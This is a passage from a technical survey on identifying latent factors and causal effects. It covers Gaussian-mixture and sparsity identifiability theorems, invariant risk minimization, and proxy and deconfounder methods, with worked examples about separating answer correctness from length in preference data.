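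The proof does not require unanimity. It also works for the group of factors that at least 95% of annotators use, or any other percentage (this extension is original). If factor i meets the threshold and factor j does not, then more people use i than j, so some people use i but not j. Step 5 applies to those people as before, so σ(j), the rival factor paired with j, is absent from the formula for i. By step 4, each rival factor has the same share of users as the true factor paired with it, so the learner can tell which coordinates belong to the group.

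A threshold of 95% would keep correctness and remove length in the population above. But if 90% of annotators reward length and only 20% check for drug interactions, any threshold low enough to keep the pharmacist's warning also keeps length.

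## Replacing the surrogate with structural assumptions, and deciding which factors are spurious

An analyst who has only a single collection of texts, without a surrogate, website labels or a panel of annotators, can still separate the factors by making assumptions about their distribution or about how they produce the text. Even if this works, the analyst has to decide which factors are spurious. That depends on cause and effect, and on what the outcome is meant to measure.

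### Factors that form clusters

Suppose responses come from two websites, but nobody recorded which website each response came from. If quality Q and padding L are normally distributed on each website, their pooled distribution is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions called components. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) proves that the components can replace the missing labels, even if the analyst doesn't know the number of components.

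They also require the mixing function to be piecewise affine, meaning that the space of factors splits into regions, and within each region the function multiplies the factors by a matrix and adds a constant. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation compute such functions.

The proof relies on the density of a Gaussian mixture being analytic, which means it equals its Taylor series near every point. Its values in one small region therefore determine its values everywhere. In a small enough region, the true model and a rival model are both affine, so a piece of one mixture must be an affine transformation of a piece of the other. The same transformation must then relate the whole mixtures.

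| Assumptions | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture; piecewise affine mixing that is one-to-one around some observed point and almost never sends infinitely many factor values to the same data point | The factors' distribution, up to an affine map |
| The same, with factors independent within each component, and two components whose variance ratios differ from factor to factor | The factors' distribution, up to order, scale and shift |
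| Either of the above, with mixing that is continuous and one-to-one everywhere | The mixing function as well, with the same ambiguity |

The same condition on variance ratios fixed the axes in the earlier comparison of two labelled websites, but here it applies to components instead of websites. With only one component, the latent factors are determined only up to a rotation, as in an ordinary variational autoencoder.

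The theorem fails if the mixing function folds the space of factors. Kivva and colleagues give the example f(z) = |z|. Suppose the factor has three equally likely clusters with the same variance, centred at −2, −1 and 3 in one model and at −2, 1 and 3 in another. The absolute values have the same distribution in both models, but no affine map turns one factor into the other, because the gaps between neighbouring clusters are 1 and 4 in the first model and 3 and 2 in the second.

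With real data nobody knows the true factors, so Kivva and colleagues tested whether training gives stable results. They trained a model with clustered factors ten times on images of handwritten digits. The factors from different runs had an average correlation of about 0.7 on a strict measure and over 0.9 on a more lenient one. Stable factors can still be wrong, for example if the true ones do not form normally distributed clusters.

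### Factors whose density has a kink

*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) reverses these assumptions. It requires the mixing function and its inverse to be analytic, and the log density of each factor to have a kink, a point where its slope jumps. The factors must be independent and all have the same known distribution. The main example is the Laplace distribution, whose log density at scale 1 is −|z| plus a constant.

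Suppose Q and L have this distribution, and a rival model uses Q̂ and L̂ with the same distribution. The formula for changing variables gives

|Q̂| + |L̂| − |Q| − |L| = log |det J|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of (Q̂, L̂) with respect to (Q, L). The right side is analytic. On the left, |Q| has a crease along the line Q = 0, so one of the rival's terms must have a crease there to cancel it. This means that one rival factor, say Q̂, is zero exactly where Q is zero.

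We can then write Q̂ = rQ, where r is an analytic function of both factors that is never zero. The two creases combine into (|r| − 1)|Q|, which must be analytic. The product of |Q| and an analytic function is analytic only if that function is zero everywhere, so |r| = 1 and Q̂ = ±Q. The same argument applies to L. In general, the factors are recovered up to their order, their signs and possibly a shift.

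This rules out converting each factor to a normal scale, rotating, and converting back, because the conversion is not analytic at zero when the factors are Laplace. The theorem does not apply to normal or Gamma factors, because their densities have no kink inside their range and the conversion is therefore analytic.

The theorem is also limited in practice, because on a bounded region analytic functions can approximate any smooth function as closely as we like, including the rivals that the theorem excludes. Manring and Huang therefore warn that some kinked distributions with a bounded range, such as the triangular distribution, are identifiable in theory but not in practice. Piecewise affine functions raise a similar concern, since with enough pieces they can approximate a varying rotation. Success with a very flexible network then depends partly on whether training favours simple functions.

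### Restricting only the mixing function

Other theorems assume little about the factors beyond independence and instead restrict the mixing function, for example to conformal maps, which preserve angles. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022), Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that with two factors, this restriction leaves only a rotation undetermined. If the factors are normally distributed, the data cannot rule out that rotation.

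Another class of functions preserves volume. This restriction does not rule out the earlier alternative that rotates each ring of points by its own angle, because those rotations leave every area unchanged. Manring and Huang cite a 2022 theorem that adds observed class labels, with at least two classes that are distinct but overlap, so it still requires an auxiliary variable.

A third approach requires the mixing function to be the gradient of a convex function. The effect of factor 1 on feature 2 must then equal the effect of factor 2 on feature 1. This equality fails even in the simple case X1 = Q and X2 = Q + L, because quality (Q) affects the second feature but padding (L) does not affect the first.

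Requiring only that different factors have effects at right angles is a weaker assumption than requiring a conformal map. It excludes Darmois's construction, but according to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), nobody has shown that it gives full identifiability by itself.

### Features that depend on few factors

Zheng and colleagues instead assume that each observed feature depends on only some of the factors. A feature depends on a factor if its derivative with respect to that factor is nonzero somewhere. Their main condition, structural sparsity, requires that for each factor there is a set of features that all depend on it and have no other factor in common. The analyst then looks for a perfectly fitting model with independent factors and as few dependencies of features on factors as possible.

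For example, suppose Q and L are independent standard normal variables, and an analyst measures five features of each response. The table gives the weight of each factor in each feature, first in the true model and then after a 45° rotation.

| Feature, relative to its average | Q | L | Q̂ = (Q − L)/√2 | L̂ = (Q + L)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Sources cited | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
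| Word count | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Filler phrases | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Repeated points | 0 | 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |

Both models give the same distribution for the five features, but the true one has six nonzero weights and the rotated one has nine. Rotating by an angle that isn't a multiple of 45° gives ten. Choosing the sparsest model therefore recovers Q and L up to order and sign, even though linear ICA cannot separate normal factors.

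Zheng and colleagues have a theorem for linear mixtures like this one, with more features than factors. For every group of two or more factors, the number of features the group influences, minus the rank of the matrix that marks the shared influences, must be larger than the number of features that any single factor in the group influences. Here, five features minus a rank of 1 is 4, which is larger than the three features each factor influences. The nonzero weights must also come from a continuous distribution, which prevents coincidental cancellations.

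The paper's main theorem allows nonlinear mixing but requires equal numbers of factors and features. It also requires that the mixing function and its inverse be smooth, and that the fitted model have no more dependencies than the true one. Under these conditions, recovery is component-wise. The proof resembles that of the annotator theorem, with features in place of annotators.

The theorem also assumes that dependencies do not cancel. Roughly, if a feature depends on a true factor whose formula contains some rival factor, the feature must depend on that rival factor in the rival model. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a mild condition that excludes special parameter values. The following counterexample, which is original, shows how much depends on it in their linear version of the theorem. Let the three factors be independent standard normal variables, and let

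X1 = Q + 2L, X2 = L + 2A, X3 = A + 2Q.

Structural sparsity holds, because Q is the only factor in both X1 and X3, L the only one in both X1 and X2, and A the only one in both X2 and X3. Each feature has variance 5, and each pair has covariance 2. Now consider the rival

X1 = 2Q̂ + L̂, X2 = 2L̂ + Â, X3 = 2Â + Q̂.

It has the same variances and covariances, and so the same distribution. It also has the same pattern of zeros. Yet its quality factor is

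Q̂ = (2Q + 2L − A)/3,

which gives length as much weight as quality. When we rewrite Q + 2L in terms of the rival's factors, Â appears in both Q and L but cancels from the sum. Only the assumption about cancellation excludes this rival.

The problem remains for three factors even when the mixing is nonlinear. Unless each feature depends on a single factor, structural sparsity with three features requires the cyclic pattern above, which has six dependencies. Darmois's construction, applied to the features one after another, makes X1 depend on one new factor, X2 on at most two and X3 on at most three. The total is at most six, so counting dependencies cannot rule out this construction.

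Zheng and colleagues discuss other cases where sparsity fails. For example, if several microphones are close together among a group of animals, every microphone records almost every animal. Sparsity can also fail for text when the observed features are coordinates from a language model, because each coordinate may depend on many factors. Rotating those coordinates can change the number of zeros without changing the information they contain.

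### Noise that depends on the factors

Most of these theorems assume either no noise or additive noise that is independent of the factors. Real measurements often don't meet this assumption. For example, word counts may vary more among heavily padded answers than among short ones.

In *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) allow noise of any form, including noise that depends on the factors and that inverting the mixing function cannot remove. They first prove that the factors can be recovered up to an ambiguity within certain submanifolds (lower-dimensional surfaces). Under further conditions on the variability of either the structure or the distributions, only trivial ambiguities remain. They use the method to estimate true GDP growth from alternative measurements.

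Some condition on the measurements is unavoidable. Suppose a single feature equals quality plus independent normal noise and has variance 2. Quality and noise could each have variance 1, or quality could have variance 1.5 and noise 0.5, and the data would be the same.

### Separated factors have no labels

None of these theorems shows which factor is spurious. Suppose a question-and-answer website marks half of its answers as accepted. Let Y be 1 if an answer is accepted, C be 1 if it is correct, and L be 1 if it is long. C and L each match Y 90% of the time, independently given Y.

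| Which factors match acceptance | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both correctness and length | 0.81 |
| Correctness only | 0.09 |
| Length only | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.01 |

Two histories could produce exactly this table. In one, readers accept correct answers, with 10% exceptions, and authors then expand the accepted answers. In the other, readers accept long answers, and authors then fix the mistakes in them. Swapping the columns for C and L leaves the distribution unchanged, so no algorithm given only the distribution can tell which factor is spurious.

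The difference matters on a new website where authors never edit accepted answers. If correctness led to acceptance, a predictor based on correctness would still be right 90% of the time, but one based on length could be right only half the time. In the other history, the results are reversed.

A person could read some of the answers and work out which column measures length, but this would not show whether length influenced acceptance.

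A third history also fits, in which both correctness and length come before the choice. In this history, readers accept 98.8% of answers that are both correct and long, half of those that are only one of the two, and 1.2% of those that are neither. They use both factors equally, so length is spurious only if the developer decides it should not count.

### Invariance without environment labels

The symmetry in this example makes the problem easy to see, but the problem remains when one factor predicts better than the other. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) study data pooled from several unrecorded environments, such as websites or time periods. They treat the direct causes of the label as invariant features, because the label's distribution given those causes does not change when other parts of the system do.

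In their example, two binary features X1 and X2 match the label 75% and 85% of the time, independently given the label. This is consistent with two different processes:

- X1 determines the label with 75% reliability everywhere. The label then influences X2, which matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- X2 determines the label with 85% reliability everywhere. The label then influences X1, which matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

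If the environments are equally large, the pooled distributions are identical. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the spurious features are associated with the label, another process, in which some of those features are invariant, gives the same distribution of data and labels.

They demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The digit's shape is invariant in one dataset, and its colour is invariant in the other. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy.

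| Method | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| A method that infers environments from a biased model's errors | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from the failures of a simple model | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Invariant risk minimization, with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The method that infers environments does well on the first dataset because its built-in assumption about which feature is spurious happens to be right there, but that assumption is wrong on the second dataset.

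Lin and colleagues then add an auxiliary variable, such as when or where each example was recorded. Their method uses this variable to sort examples into environments, choosing the division that makes the predictor look most unstable. It measures instability by how much the error falls when each environment gets its own final classifier. It then trains the representation to keep both the overall error and this instability low.

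In the example above, a variable that reveals the environment resolves the ambiguity, because only the spurious feature's match rate changes between environments. A variable unrelated to the environments would not help, since the match rates would be the same in every group. A variable that reveals the label would be harmful because it would make even correctness look unstable, since a classifier that always predicts acceptance has no errors within a group of accepted answers.

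Invariance, as Lin and colleagues use it, requires the distribution of the label given the factor to be the same in every environment, whereas the independence in the surrogate theorem of Ng and colleagues requires the distribution of the factor itself to be the same for every value of the surrogate. If one website has better answers than another but readers on both judge quality in the same way, quality meets the first requirement but not the second.

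### What known environments identify

Invariant risk minimization (Arjovsky et al., 2019) looks for a representation on which a single predictor is optimal in every training environment. Among such predictors, it chooses the one with the lowest total training error. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) shows that the version used in practice can fail to find the invariant feature.

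The labels are +1 and −1. Digit shape does not match the label 10% of the time in every environment, while colour does not match it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Under the full definition, only two predictors are invariant. One always predicts zero, and the other predicts +0.8 or −0.8 depending on shape. Any two environments with different colour mismatch rates are enough to establish this.

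The practical version uses a weaker test, which requires only that multiplying the predictions by a constant cannot reduce the error in any environment. A predictor that outputs ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29 when they disagree passes this test. Its training error is lower than the shape-based predictor's, so the method chooses it. When colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the chosen predictor has a squared-error loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the shape-based predictor. Adding more training environments in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time would not change the choice.

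Even the full definition can lead to a poor choice when several predictors are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant predictors. One has the same error in every environment, while the other's error varies. If the second has the lower error in the training environments, the method selects it, although it is worse in other environments.

A predictor can also be invariant across the training environments but not beyond them. Kamath and colleagues show that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments. But if the data are discrete and their probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's parameters, then under the full definition of invariance, almost any two training environments are enough to ensure that an invariant predictor stays invariant in other environments. This is again because an analytic function's behavior on part of its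 domain determines its behavior on the rest.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes exactly which sets of observed variables are invariant. The setting has no unobserved common causes. A set is invariant if the distribution of the outcome given that set is the same in every environment. Patel makes three assumptions:

- No environment changes how the outcome responds to its direct causes.
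- If a set contains an effect of the outcome, the environments differ enough to show that it is not invariant.
- If a set leaves out a direct cause, the environments differ enough to show this too.

The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain every direct cause of the outcome and none of its direct or indirect effects. The set of direct causes is the smallest of these, but there can be many others, because adding an irrelevant variable to an invariant set leaves it invariant.

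This result offers little protection against biases in preference data. Annotators choose after reading the response, so the choice has no effect on the response's factors. Under Patel's assumptions, the set of all factors is therefore invariant. Taking the smallest invariant set removes only factors that do not influence the choice. If annotators like long answers on every website, length is a direct cause of the choice and remains in the set.

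The smallest invariant set can also be wrong if the environments differ in too few ways. Suppose a rating is the sum of quality, padding and noise, quality and padding are independent, and only the distribution of padding differs between two websites. The distribution of the rating given padding is the same on both websites because the distribution of quality is the same. The distribution of the rating given quality changes because average padding changes. The smallest invariant set is therefore padding alone. A word limit that affects only padding is the kind of surrogate that Ng and colleagues need, but here it would lead the analyst to discard quality.

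Testing invariance is difficult even when the assumptions hold. In Patel's simulations, two natural tests wrongly rejected the true set of direct causes 49% and 100% of the time when the relationships were linear, against a target of 5%. The test Patel adopted had error rates of 6% to 9%.

### Non-spurious factors as sufficient causes

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, define non-spuriousness by what would happen if a feature changed. Let Z be the representation, and let Y(Z = z) be the label that would result if we set Z to z. The probability of sufficiency, a concept from Judea Pearl's work on causality, is

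PS = P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y).

The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding a feature would produce the label in cases that lack both. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog would make an annotator label it "dog", so the face is non-spurious. Adding grass would not, so grass is spurious even if it often appears with dogs.

In the website example, suppose correctness leads to acceptance and authors then expand the accepted answers. Making an unaccepted answer longer would never get it accepted, so length has a PS of 0, while correctness has a PS of at least 0.89. If length leads to acceptance instead, these values are reversed, although the observed data are the same.

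Even a randomised experiment would not determine PS exactly, because we cannot see what would have happened to the same answer both with and without the feature. Wang and Jordan therefore use a lower bound. They also want representations to be efficient, meaning that removing a feature would remove the label. The probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient is at least

P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z)),

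where "do" means that we set the feature ourselves. In the history where correctness leads to acceptance, this bound is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for correctness and 0 for length.

To estimate such effects from observational data, Wang and Jordan assume that the label depends only on the object that annotators see, with no confounder between them. This excludes both histories in which authors edit their answers after acceptance. In the remaining history, where readers use both factors, making an answer correct raises its chance of acceptance from 0.26 to 0.74 if its length stays the same. Making it long has the same effect. Length is then no more spurious than correctness, because this definition depends on what influences the label, not on what the developer wants to reward.

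### Recovering the common cause

The observed features X1, ..., Xm, such as pixels or word counts, are usually correlated. Wang and Jordan attribute this to an unobserved common cause U, such as the design of an image. We need to know U to say what it means to change one feature while leaving the design alone. Let the representation be f(X), and suppose it uses only some of the features. They prove that its effect can be estimated under three conditions:

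- **Pinpointability.** The features together determine U, so that U = h(X) for some function h that we know up to an invertible transformation.
- **Positivity, or overlap.** At any given value of U, the features that the representation uses can still take all their possible values.
- **Observability.** Every combination of values of those features can occur in the data. This fails if one of them is an exact function of the others.

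The effect is then

P(Y | do(f(X) = z)) = ∫ P(Y | f(X) = z, h(X) = u) P(u) du.

This compares cases with the same value of the common cause but different values of the representation, then averages over the common cause. Here U does not confound the text and the label, unlike in the related dispute over recovering a confounder from many causes.

Pinpointability is plausible when a few underlying variables influence many features. Suppose each feature equals U plus its own independent noise, and that U and the noise terms are normal with variance 1. After we observe m features, the remaining variance of U is 1/(m + 1). This is 0.17 for five features, 0.01 for 99 and 0.001 for 999. In one example, Wang and Jordan treat a variance below 0.01 as small enough, though they note that this threshold is subjective. The calculation assumes that the model of the features is correct.

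But a representation that measures something using many features may have almost no variation left once U is known. In the same model, let the representation be the average of k features.

| Features averaged | Standard deviation at a fixed value of U | Share of variance explained by U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

To estimate the effect of raising the representation by 1, we need cases with the same U whose representations differ by 1. Among cases with the same U, a difference of 1 is one standard deviation for a single feature but ten for the average of 100 features, so for the average, such cases practically never occur. If the representation used every feature, it would violate positivity outright, because the features determine U.

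Wang and Jordan therefore penalise representations that U predicts well during training. They also note that positivity is more likely to hold for a representation that uses only a few features, such as pixels that are far apart. Overall quality, by contrast, affects word choice, structure and accuracy throughout a response. This makes quality easy to recover, but if quality is part of U, there are no responses with the same U and different quality to compare.

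## Unmeasured confounders in causal inference, with and without proxies

In Wang and Jordan's model, the common cause U does not directly affect the label. If it did, it would be a confounder, and an analyst who ignored it would estimate the effect incorrectly even with unlimited data.

Take the earlier example of medical experts and jargon. Let U be expertise, X the use of jargon and Y the user's approval. If somebody had recorded U, the effect of X would be

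P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_u P(Y | X = x, U = u) P(U = u).

Suppose half of the users are experts, and 80% of the answers they receive contain jargon, compared with 20% for other users. Approval rates are as follows.

| | Answers with jargon | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 80% |
| Other users | 30% | 60% |

In the pooled data, users approve of 78% of answers with jargon and 64% of plain ones, so jargon seems to raise approval by 14 points. The formula gives 60% with jargon and 70% without, so jargon actually lowers approval by 10 points.

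### Correcting for a proxy with known error rates

Suppose nobody recorded expertise, but user profiles show whether someone has a medical job. 80% of experts and 20% of other users have one. Comparing only users with the same job status reduces the bias but does not remove it. Jargon still appears to raise approval by about 8 points, because each group contains both experts and non-experts.

An analyst who knows the two percentages can do better. Among 1,000 answers, users with a medical job approved of 294 answers with jargon, and users without one approved of 96. Let e and n be the unknown numbers of these approvals that came from experts and non-experts. If job status is unrelated to jargon and approval once we know a user's expertise, then

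0.8e + 0.2n = 294,
0.2e + 0.8n = 96.

The solution is e = 360 and n = 30. Of all 500 answers with jargon, 340 went to users with a medical job. The same calculation with these totals gives 400 answers for experts and 100 for other users. The approval rates are therefore 360/400 = 90% for experts and 30/100 = 30% for other users, as in the table. Repeating this for plain answers gives the remaining values for the formula.

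This is the matrix adjustment method of Greenland and Lash, which Kuroki and Pearl used in 2014 to identify causal effects. The analyst inverts the matrix of probabilities P(W | U) of each value of the proxy W given each value of the confounder U. If experts and non-experts were equally likely to have a medical job, this matrix would be singular. The two equations would then contain the same information, so we would know e + n but not e or n separately.

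A nearly singular matrix also makes the estimates sensitive to chance variation. If chance moves 10 approvals from users without a medical job to users with one, the estimate of e rises by 17. If the percentages were 55% and 45% instead of 80% and 20%, it would rise by 100.

### Two proxies with unknown error rates

Analysts rarely know how often a proxy is wrong. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) shows that a second proxy can remove the need to know this. Let V record whether the user's question contains technical terms. V may influence whether the answer contains jargon, but it must be unrelated to approval given expertise and jargon. W may influence approval directly, but it must be unrelated to V and X given expertise.

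The data below are consistent with the same population. Overall, half of the users have a medical job.

| Answer | Question | Users with a medical job | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Technical | 74% | 84% |
| Jargon | Everyday | 44% | 54% |
| Plain | Technical | 56% | 72% |
| Plain | Everyday | 26% | 62% |

For answers that contain jargon, we want the approval rate we would see if experts were as common among their readers as in the whole population. We can't count experts, but we can mix the two rows so that half of the readers have a medical job. This takes a weight of 0.2 on technical questions and 0.8 on everyday ones. Since job status depends only on expertise, half of the readers in this mixture are experts too. Their approval rate is 0.2 × 84% + 0.8 × 54% = 60%, which is the correct answer. For plain answers, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the result is 70%.

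In matrix form, for confounders and proxies with k categories each, the result is

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | V, x) P(W | V, x)⁻¹ P(W).

Every term on the right comes from observed data. Kuroki and Pearl's method first has to recover the error rates P(W | U), which is generally impossible if W influences the outcome directly. The formula above avoids this step.

For continuous variables, the analyst looks for a function h of the proxy that satisfies

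P(y | v, x) = ∫ h(w, x, y) p(w | v, x) dw for every v,

and then averages h over the whole population's distribution of W. In the example, h is 1.1 for users with a medical job who read jargon, and 0.1 for those without one. These values aren't probabilities, but their average is 0.6. If all the variables are jointly normal, two linear regressions are enough. Let α₁ and α₂ be the coefficients of V and X in a regression for Y, and β₁ and β₂ their coefficients in a regression for W. The effect of X is then α₂ − α₁β₂/β₁.

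### Completeness and the richness of a proxy

Job status has only two values, so it cannot correct for a confounder with three. Suppose users are laypeople, nurses or doctors, and that 20% of laypeople, 50% of nurses and 80% of doctors list a medical job. The table shows two possible sets of approvals for answers with jargon.

| | Readers of jargon | Approvals, first version | Approvals, second version |
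|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Nurses | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Doctors | 200 | 180 | 200 |

Both versions have 330 approvals, 210 of them from users with a medical job, so we cannot tell the versions apart from the data even if we know the error rates exactly. If half of all users are laypeople and a quarter belong to each of the other two groups, the approval rate under do(jargon) is 52.5% in the first version and 60% in the second.

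The second version adds 20 approvals from laypeople, removes 40 from nurses and adds 20 from doctors. The proxy doesn't register this change because 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0. Completeness is the condition that no such invisible change exists. Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026), in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, define it for a single proxy: if an integrable function δ satisfies

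∫ p(w | u) δ(u) du = 0 for almost every w,

then δ must be zero almost everywhere. For discrete variables, the integral is a sum, and the condition means that the columns of the matrix P(W | U) are linearly independent. A matrix with two rows and three columns can never meet it. So the proxy needs at least as many categories as the confounder.

Vollmer and colleagues prove that a single proxy identifies the effect if the analyst knows the mechanism that generates it from the confounder and that mechanism is complete. For a continuous confounder U, they consider a proxy W = b(U) + E, where the noise E is independent of U. The mechanism is complete if W has at least as many dimensions as U, b maps different values of U to different points, and the Fourier transform of the noise density is never zero. Normal, Laplace and gamma noise all meet the Fourier condition, which lets the analyst divide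 out the noise, as in the first step of the proof for the identifiable variational autoencoder. Completeness fails if the proxy is U² plus noise, because its distribution is the same for U and −U.

Miao, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding*, explain that completeness is stronger than correlation because it requires every variation in the confounder to show up as variation in the proxy. They also cite a proof that completeness is untestable in unrestricted models. With two discrete proxies, the analyst can check that P(W | V, x) is invertible, but this is reassuring only if the confounder has no more categories than the proxies. With binary proxies and three kinds of user, the matrix can be invertible and the formula still wrong, because a mixture can match the share of medical jobs without matching the shares of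 nurses and doctors.

### Inferring the confounder from many causes

Wang and Blei proposed a way to manage without a separate proxy in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018). Their method, the deconfounder, applies when several causes may affect an outcome, such as the jargon, citations, examples and headings in an answer. It has three steps:

1. Fit a factor model, in which the causes are independent given a latent variable, and check how well it fits.
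2. Infer the value of the latent variable for each case. This is the substitute confounder.
3. Estimate the effects of the causes while adjusting for the substitute.

The argument for the method is that a confounder that influences several causes makes them dependent on one another, so a variable that accounts for all of this dependence should capture the confounder. The method cannot find a confounder that influences only one cause, so Wang and Blei assume that all such confounders are observed.

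D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, shows that a correct factor model is not enough. Here is a simple version of the linear counterexample. Let each of four features be X_j = U + e_j, where expertise U and the noise terms are independent normal variables with variance 1. Two processes could produce the ratings:

- Y = U + noise, so the features have no effect.
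- Y = 0.2(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise, so each feature has an effect of 0.2 and there is no confounding.

The best estimate of U from the features is 0.2 times their sum, so if the second process has slightly more noise, both processes give the same distribution of features and ratings. Adjusting for the substitute confounder does not help, because the substitute is also 0.2 times the sum of the features. With 99 features, each coefficient shrinks to 0.01, but the effect of raising all of them by 1 is still either 0 or 0.99.

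D'Amour also proves a general impossibility result. Suppose the data determine the joint distribution of the causes and the confounder U, and nothing restricts how the outcome Y depends on them. Then the effect is identifiable only if it equals the observed association, in which case there is no bias to correct. The proof considers two cases. If the causes leave some uncertainty about U, the data do not determine how U and Y are related among units with the same causes. If the causes determine U completely, overlap fails, because we never see a non-expert with the causes typical of experts. Wang and Jordan's representations had the same overlap problem when they averaged too many features.

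In one simulation, D'Amour fitted a flexible model to 15,000 cases with binary causes. A weak penalty of the kind analysts often add for numerical stability could move the estimated effect anywhere in the range consistent with the data. When two proxies were added, the penalty had little effect on the estimate.

### The argument over the assumptions

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, object to the reasoning behind the substitute confounder. A variable that makes the causes independent of one another need not make them independent of something else, such as how easily a user is pleased. Their counterexample uses three binary variables. In terms of the running example, half of the users are easy to please and approve of everything, while the others approve of nothing. Easy users receive answers with only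 jargon or only citations, with equal probability. The others receive answers with both or neither, also with equal probability.

Jargon and citations are then independent, and each by itself is unrelated to the user's temperament. Because there is no dependence between the two features for a factor model to explain, its substitute confounder can be a constant. But users always approve of answers with exactly one of the features and never approve of the rest, even though neither feature affects approval.

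Wang and Blei (2020) answer in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* that the counterexamples violate the deconfounder's assumptions, which they restate with a refinement due to Imai and Jiang. They call a variable a multi-cause separator if it contains the least information that makes the causes independent. They now assume that some separator, together with the observed covariates, removes all confounding of the causes taken jointly, and that a single function of the causes determines every separator. The example of jargon and citations violates the first assumption, because the two features together still reveal the user's temperament.

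In an update to their paper, Ogburn and colleagues agree that these assumptions are enough to control confounding, but they call the claim "unsurprising and uncontroversial". They add that the assumptions create a new difficulty, because if the substitute Z equals f(X), then E[Y | X = x, Z = z] is defined only when z = f(x). They compare conditioning on any other z to asking for the average of Y when A = 1 and A² = 10. Wang and Blei acknowledge that a substitute determined by the causes violates overlap for the whole set of causes, and they rely on further assumptions to identify effects.

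The two sides therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. A problem remains, because the condition that makes the confounder recoverable also removes the comparisons needed to estimate the joint effect of all the causes. The method is also a doubtful choice for texts. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.* (2019), Wang and Blei advise against using it when the causes influence one another, as they often do in a text, where adding examples makes an answer longer.

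Proxies can solve this problem, and D'Amour points out that some of the causes may themselves be suitable proxies. In the example with four features, suppose we know that headings have no effect on ratings. Their coefficient of 0.2 must then be due entirely to confounding, and because expertise influences all four features equally, we can subtract 0.2 from the other coefficients too. According to *The Blessings of Multiple Treatments and Outcomes in Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023), Wang and Blei used this approach in 2021 by assuming that such "null proxies" exist among the causes. The 2023 paper extends the idea to several outcomes, where a cause only has to be irrelevant to some of them.

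### When most causes have no effect

Miao, Hu and colleagues prove that the analyst does not need to know which causes have no effect, as long as there are enough such causes. If c causes are associated with a q-dimensional confounder, their theorem allows at most (c − q)/2 of them to affect the outcome. For example, with a one-dimensional confounder and five confounded causes, at most two can affect the outcome.

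Suppose we add a fifth feature to the linear example and a regression gives the coefficients 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Confounding has added the same unknown amount to each. Only subtracting 0.1 leaves two or fewer active features, so the true effects are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. If the coefficients were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, subtracting either 0.1 or 0.2 would leave three active features, and we could not tell from the data which is right.

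The theorem also covers outcomes that depend on the causes and the confounder in any nonlinear way. It assumes overlap and two further conditions:

- The distribution of the causes determines their joint distribution with the confounder, up to an invertible transformation of the confounder. Many factor models satisfy this. In the linear case, each confounder must influence at least three causes.
- The distribution of the confounder given the causes is complete in any q of the confounded causes.

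The main step of the proof is to compare two outcome models that both fit the data and respect the limit. Each uses at most (c − q)/2 of the confounded causes, so together they use at most c − q and leave at least q unused. These unused causes can serve as proxies, and by completeness the two models must be the same. The proof does not require estimating any individual's value of U, so it works with a finite number of causes and avoids the overlap problem of the substitute confounder.

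This is consistent with D'Amour's impossibility theorem, because limiting the number of active causes restricts the outcome model. The limit plays the same role as sparsity across annotators, which fixed the neutral point in the Community Notes model. Unless we assume that most features have no effect, any amount of confounding fits the regression. In both cases some weights must be exactly zero, but we don't need to know which ones.

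The two results need different numbers of zeros, in different places. The annotator theorem can work with a small minority of unbiased annotators, but it requires the other annotators' weights to vary continuously, and so applies to an unlimited population. The theorem of Miao, Hu and colleagues allows a finite number of confounded causes, but requires more than half of them to be inactive.

Both can also wrongly estimate an effect as zero when several features share it. Suppose there is no confounding and the five features have true effects of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The method would subtract 0.1 from each, as before, and estimate no effect for three of them. This is a serious risk for text, where many features may each have a small effect on approval.

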